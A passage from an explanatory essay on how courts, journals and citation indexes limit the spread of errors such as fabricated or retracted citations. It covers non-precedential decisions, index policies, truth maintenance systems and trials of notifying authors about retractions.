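Institutions can also issue documents without giving them full authority. American federal appeals courts label most of their decisions non-precedential. These decisions settle the dispute between the parties but don't bind later judges, so those judges don't have to repeat any errors in them.

An error in a non-precedential decision can still spread by persuasion, because lawyers may cite any such decision a federal court has issued since 2007. Judge Neals's faulty opinion bound no other court, yet lawyers in another lawsuit submitted it as support within weeks. Labeling a decision non-precedential can also weaken the checks on it, because judges have less reason to polish an opinion that won't bind later cases, and other lawyers have less reason to study it. The label also leaves people with fewer settled rules to plan around.

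Journals can mark a paper as provisional by attaching an expression of concern while they investigate. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* reports that such notices made little difference to citations of Zatollah Asemi's trials. But those notices came years after publication. A label attached at publication might work better, since nobody could have relied on the paper before the warning appeared.

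A search index can also limit the spread of errors through its policy on references it can't match to a known work. Google Scholar's citation-only records helped Williamson's phantom article look real. According to Tay, two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't create a record when they can't match a reference to a work they already hold, so a nonexistent article has no page or citation count there. Tay considers this increasingly important because AI research tools now follow chains of citations automatically, and they can't follow one to a record that doesn't exist. In law, Lexis tries to quarantine fabricated cases so that nothing links to them, according to UNC Law Library.

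This policy doesn't stop a model from inventing the same article again, and it leaves out some real works that the index doesn't hold. Scopus and Web of Science, the main commercial indexes, compromise by keeping unmatched references in a separate search that few people use. Librarians can still find the references there, but casual readers won't mistake them for papers.

### Recording what rests on what

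The designs described so far try to keep errors out or hold them back. When an error gets through anyway, someone has to find every document that relied on it. Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built programs that drew long chains of conclusions and sometimes had to take one back.

A truth maintenance system records why a program treats each statement as true. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) explains Jon Doyle's 1979 version, which stores each conclusion with the statements that directly support it. When a user withdraws a statement, the system follows these links forward and withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. The system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labels each conclusion with the sets of starting assumptions that would be enough to support it, so it doesn't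 have to retrace the links.

Take three medical documents: a trial, a review that relies only on the trial, and a guideline that relies on the review. The guideline's authors also analyzed hospital records, which would have justified their recommendation without the review. In de Kleer's system the labels would be:

- Trial: {trial}
- Review: {trial}
- Guideline: {trial} or {records}

If the journal retracts the trial, every set that contains it disappears. The review has no support left, but the guideline still has the hospital records. If the recommendation had needed both the trial and the records, its label would have been {trial, records}, and it would have lost its support too. An ordinary reference list would look the same in both cases.

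Such labels would also expose false agreement. Ten decisions that copied their deadline from *Harlow* would all carry the label {*Harlow*}, so a lawyer could see that they amount to one source. Labels could also record which AI model supplied a claim. An institution that discovered a mistake in the model's answers could then find documents that got the mistake from the model independently, which it couldn't do by following citations. But authors would have to admit how they used AI and remember which sentences it affected.

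Doyle's method has trouble with circular support. If a newspaper cites Wikipedia and Wikipedia cites the newspaper, each can seem to justify the other even after the original source is gone. De Kleer's labels avoid this because they trace every claim back to its starting assumptions. Neither system can determine which source is wrong when two conflict. Shapiro notes that they can list what might be wrong, but that choosing among the possibilities is much harder.

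No court or journal keeps records this detailed, but some tools use citations as a rough substitute. Guillaume Cabanac's Feet of Clay Detector has flagged more than 1,700 papers that rely on retracted work, according to Academica Group's *Researchers build tools to identify the research papers built on retracted studies*. Tracking citations misses papers that rely on a retracted study second-hand, such as the 23 that took the falsified omega-3 results from other articles. It also picks up many papers that mention a retracted study without depending on it.

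Two randomized trials tested whether telling authors about retractions helps. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In early 2024 they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one group, and none about the other. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in new citations. Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question said they had not known about any of the retractions listed in their email.

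The emails may still have helped the people who received them. The trial counted new citations, many of which probably came from authors who had never cited the article before and so got no email. It didn't measure whether anyone corrected the papers that already cited the retracted work.

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology as evidence. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 of these publications, usually substantially. They wrote to authors, and in some cases editors, about 86 of the publications, up to three times each. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies, but no more corrections. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected, and those whose findings were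 likely to change were corrected no more often than the rest.

Authors gain little by reopening old work, so finding the affected documents is not enough. A truth maintenance system withdraws unsupported conclusions automatically, while journals leave them in place until someone acts. Avenell's team recommends reversing this default by marking affected publications until their authors resolve the concern. Some marks would be unfair, since a review may not depend on the retracted trial it included. Academica Group reports that some authors already feel tools that mark publications cast needless doubt on their research. A notice that states only which retracted trial a review included would be accurate whether or not the review depends on that trial.

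### Who bears the cost

Most of these designs put the work on someone other than the person who made the mistake:

| Design | Errors it mainly limits | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Citing by identifier | Fabricated citations | Companies that build the tools |
| Automated checkers | Fabricated citations | Editors and clerks who look up the flagged references |
| Verification rules and suspensions | Fabricated citations, perhaps misrepresented sources | Authors, lawyers and people without lawyers |
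| Independent checks | All three kinds | Second reviewers and early litigants |
| Limited authority | Any error that others would have to follow | People who want a settled answer |
| Strict index policies | Fabricated citations | Authors of real works that the index lacks |
| Dependence records | Inherited errors, once someone finds the source | All authors, and whoever maintains the records |

The cheapest designs stop the errors that are already easiest to catch. A company can build identifier-only citation once and use it for millions of answers, but someone has to pay for each independent check of substance. If reading a source properly takes 20 minutes, checking a paper with 50 references takes about 17 hours, which no journal could manage for every submission.

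Checking could be practical for the few documents that many others rely on. In the earlier example, where one document in ten has thirty successors and the rest have none, checking only that tenth would cover all of the copying. Such documents are hard to identify in advance, but a citation index could flag a document for checking once its citations pass some threshold. For Porter and Jick's letter, a check after fifty citations would have led someone to read its five sentences and compare them with what the citing articles claimed, long before the total reached 608.
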